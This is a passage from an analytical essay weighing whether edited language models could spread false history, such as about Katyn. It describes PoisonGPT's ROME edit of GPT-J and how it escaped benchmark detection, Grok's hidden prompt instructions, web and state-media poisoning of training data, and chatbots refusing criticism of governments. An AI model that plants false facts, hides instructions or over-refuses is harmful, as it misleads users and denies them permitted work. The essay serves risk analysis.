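It also tested framing, whereas an edit changes a fact. Experiments on memory come closer to testing the effect of changed facts. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) gave 180 people an article, then had some of them read a summary of it or discuss it with a chatbot. A misleading chatbot caused significantly more false recollections than a misleading summary did. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), a chatbot asked people misleading questions about a crime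 they had watched on video. These people formed nearly three times as many false memories as a control group, and a week later 36.8% of their responses still contained the false details.

PsyPost notes that the people in the 180-person experiment had only one source, no personal stake in the subject and no chance to check anything. That is unlike how people form views on matters they care about, but fairly close to the situation of someone in Canada or Brazil who asks about Katyn once, out of curiosity. Such a person has no memory of the event to compete with a false answer, so the answer may well be easier to plant than a false detail about something they saw.

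A more serious objection is that an edit affects only answers about the edited event. If one in 100,000 of those 1.2 billion users asked about Katyn in a given week, that would be 12,000 people, a tiny audience compared with state television's. The number would grow if journalists, teachers and encyclopedia editors copied the answer into their own work. Youssef and colleagues judge the people who read those copies to be the most vulnerable group, because they may not know that a model supplied the text, but nobody has measured how vulnerable they are.

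### Who can alter a model that people use?

The best-known demonstration is *PoisonGPT* (2023), in which Huynh and Hardouin used ROME to change one fact in GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. They linked the subject "first man who landed on the moon" to Yuri Gagarin, who was the first person in space but died in 1968, the year before the landing.

Mithril Security uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", a misspelling of EleutherAI. In its post, the company imagines a school that downloads this copy by mistake and builds a history chatbot on it. When a pupil asks who first set foot on the moon, the chatbot names Gagarin, but it answers another question correctly.

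Huynh and Hardouin also ran both models on ToxiGen, which tests whether a model recognizes hateful text, and the scores differed by 0.1 percentage points. They took this as evidence that the edit was hard to detect with tests, but ToxiGen would miss nearly any change to what a model says about the moon landing. A few hundred questions about spaceflight would have been a better check. Huynh and Hardouin also had a commercial interest in the result, because their company, Mithril Security, was about to launch a tool for proving where a model came from.

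The demonstration showed that an outsider could make such an edit and publish it under a misleading name, but not that anyone would be fooled. Only EleutherAI's own administrators can upload to its page, so the trick depended on somebody mistyping the name. Hugging Face disabled the copy because Huynh and Hardouin publicly admitted what they had done, not because a check had flagged it.

Hugging Face now scans uploaded files for malicious code, but this doesn't catch edited facts, because an edit only changes the numbers in a matrix. No large hub appears to test whether a model's facts match those of the original model named by its uploader. Youssef and colleagues describe a more likely trick than a misspelt name, in which someone publishes a model that really is better at summarizing news and hides an edit in it. They propose that hubs verify the training that uploaders claim to have done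 and give a badge to publishers who declare their edits. Verification is the more useful idea, because a forger would not apply for the badge, but it is also far more expensive.

Youssef and colleagues consider the objection that most people use commercial chatbots, which outsiders can't edit. They reply that journalists and organisations with confidential material often prefer models they can run themselves, and that a company's own employees might alter its weights. Both points are fair, but these journalists and organisations are still a small audience for an outsider, and most of them probably download well-known models from the official page.

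A developer can change the weights of its own chatbot whenever it likes, and a government may be able to order it to do so, as the rules for Chinese models suggest. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement about companies that train models to "surreptitiously" distort answers to factual questions for ideological reasons. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the commission's premise speculative.

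There seems to be no documented case of a localized edit being used to change a historical fact outside research. Every malicious use that Youssef and colleagues list is a researcher's demonstration. The lack of cases is only modest evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful edit would be hard to notice, and users who noticed a false answer would probably assume it was an ordinary error.

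### Would other sources correct the answer?

The August 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard is fairly good news on this point. Huo explains that NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that China, Iran, Russia or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the falsehood was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July they put the 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access.

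*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. Of their 180 answers, 12 (7%) did not challenge the falsehood at all, and nearly a fifth were muddled. The search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages (15%), where a failure meant that every relevant link repeated the false claim. The 62 AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links below them. Bing's summaries failed on most of the questions for which they appeared, while Google's were mostly right.

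Google objected that many of the failed answers still contained useful context and links, and that the questions were unlike normal searches. The 180 chatbot answers also all concern the same 15 stories, so the effective sample is smaller than 180.

It is unclear how much this helps with an edited model, because the stories were so recent that the chatbots probably relied more on web search than on their weights. Asked about Katyn, a chatbot would rely more on its weights, and if it had a confident stored answer, it might not search at all. OpenAI reported in 2026 that use of search in ChatGPT had nearly tripled in a year, but nobody seems to have published how often chatbots search before answering a settled historical question. If the chatbot did search, it would probably find and give the true account, since an accurate passage in the model's context tends to override both localized edits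 and beliefs implanted by training on documents.

How often models reject false claims also depends on the subject. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of the rest, according to Abu-Fadel. Models did worse where there were many questionable sources and few reliable ones. Much has been written about Katyn in many languages, but there is very little in English about the Augustów roundup, and a forger could add to that small literature.

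Readers can also check a chatbot's claims themselves. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 4% of people in 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. That is a little under half of the roughly 9% who used chatbots for news. People tend to overstate such habits, and they have more reason to check a news story than a fact about 1940.

Still, a false answer can be corrected without every reader checking it. If one historian notices that a popular chatbot blames the German army for Katyn and a newspaper prints the story, the developer will have to explain itself. Rival chatbots make such errors easier to notice, because anyone can ask several of them the same question in a minute. The third premise is therefore weak for famous events in countries with a free press. It is much stronger where one government controls the chatbot, the search results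 and the school library, because that government can also stop newspapers from printing the historian's findings.

### What cheaper methods can already do

Anyone who runs a chat service can change its answers with an instruction, and in 2025 this happened three times with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Waight, Yang and colleagues note in *State media control influences large language models* (2026) that xAI acknowledged a software change had steered Grok towards a political topic. In July Grok produced racist and antisemitic posts after its instructions changed to permit "politically incorrect" claims, according to Shu and colleagues.

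During the May incident, Grok also produced a reply expressing scepticism that six million Jews died in the Holocaust. A later reply attributed this to the same unauthorized change, but a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence, so the cause isn't certain.

Users noticed all three changes quickly because the results were bizarre and appeared in public. A narrow instruction about one massacre would attract less attention. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after the May incident. If other companies do the same, a forger inside one of them would have more reason to change the weights instead of the prompt.

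Outsiders can publish false pages and wait for chatbots to find them. In 2024 NewsGuard tested chatbots with 19 false narratives from a Russian network of 167 websites, and the chatbots failed to recognize some of the sites as fronts. A year later it tested ten chatbots on claims from another network, Pravda. According to Daily Declaration's *Sobering Study Uncovers Russian Propaganda in AI Chatbots* (2025), they repeated the claims 33% of the time, and seven cited the network's articles as sources. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports NewsGuard's finding that false answers on news topics rose from 18% to 35% in a year, during which chatbots stopped declining to answer. NPR's 2026 test found a lower failure rate, which may reflect better models, but it used different questions and scoring.

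A state can also influence models just by controlling its own press. Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for passages that match articles scripted or promoted by the Chinese state. They found matches in about 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of this text had spread to places where a reader would not recognize it as official.

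They trained Llama 2 13B, an open model with little Chinese in its original training data, on additional state-scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, about as many documents as it took to implant a single false claim in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese news about the same events had a weaker effect.

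Waight and colleagues then looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. They asked commercial models about each country's government in that language, and the answers were more favourable where the press was less free. This is only a correlation, and it concerns attitudes to governments, not historical facts. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that the researchers found no evidence that governments had influenced chatbots on purpose. Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the main tests on current models and found that the pattern still held, and that newer models had memorized more of the state media's phrases than older ones.

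In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* Using an Australian internet address, it asked ten commercial models to write flyers and poems critical of various governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the king of Thailand and cited Thai law. The Board could not establish whether the cause was training data, safety training, a deliberate restriction or some mixture. It wants companies to publish the government requests they receive and to tell users when a law or official pressure has affected an answer. None of the Board's requests concerned the past, but a government that benefits from this kind of caution does not need to edit a model.

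| Method | Who can use it | What it affects | Main drawback for a forger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | Whoever runs the service | That service only | The text may leak |
| Output filter | Whoever runs the service | That service only | Blocked answers are conspicuous |
| Planted web pages | Anyone | Any model that finds or trains on them | The pages are public, and results are unpredictable |
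| State-controlled press | A government | Mainly answers in its own language | Slow, and hard to aim at one fact |
| Localized edit | Anyone who has the weights | Every copy of the edited model | Ends when a newly trained model replaces it |

The main advantage of an edit over a hidden instruction or a filter is that it is copied along with the model's weights. An edit also targets one event, while most of the alternatives either affect much more or can't be targeted at all. But developers replace their models often, so a forger has to edit each newly trained model, whereas propaganda on the web can influence every model that trains on it.

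### The weakest premise for each actor

The second premise is weakest for an outsider who uploads an altered copy. The edit is easy, but hardly anyone will use the copy unless it outperforms the original at something. A foreign government without access to a developer is in much the same position, and it can reach a far larger audience with less work by planting pages.

An employee acting alone inside an AI company may have access to a popular model, but the fourth premise is doubtful in this case. xAI blamed employees for two of the Grok incidents, and those employees had changed the model's instructions, not its weights. A change to the weights probably has to get past more colleagues and more tests before release.

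The fourth premise is also the weakest for a company that wants to distort its own chatbot's answers. The company can give the chatbot an instruction and remove it later, or put the falsehood in the weights by adding invented documents to the next round of training. Most companies also have little to gain from a false account of the Katyn massacre, and much to lose if someone discovers it.

A government that directs a developer has the clearest motive to edit a model. At home, the fourth premise is again the weakest, because the government can already use filters, training rules and its control of the press. If the developer also releases the model's weights abroad, users there can remove the filters and write their own instructions, so the government can influence them only through what is in the weights. Editing is then useful, but the third premise becomes the weakest, because those users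 also have other models, foreign books and a free press.

The argument that edited models could change public beliefs about the past is strongest for a model that a government supplies to its own schools to run offline. Pupils would ask it about history for schoolwork, the government would choose the weights, and the textbooks would agree with the answers. Packaging an instruction with the model would take less work, but a teacher could open the file and read it. The government would probably still do better to train the model on invented documents than to make a localized edit, which would not hold up well when pupils asked follow-up questions.
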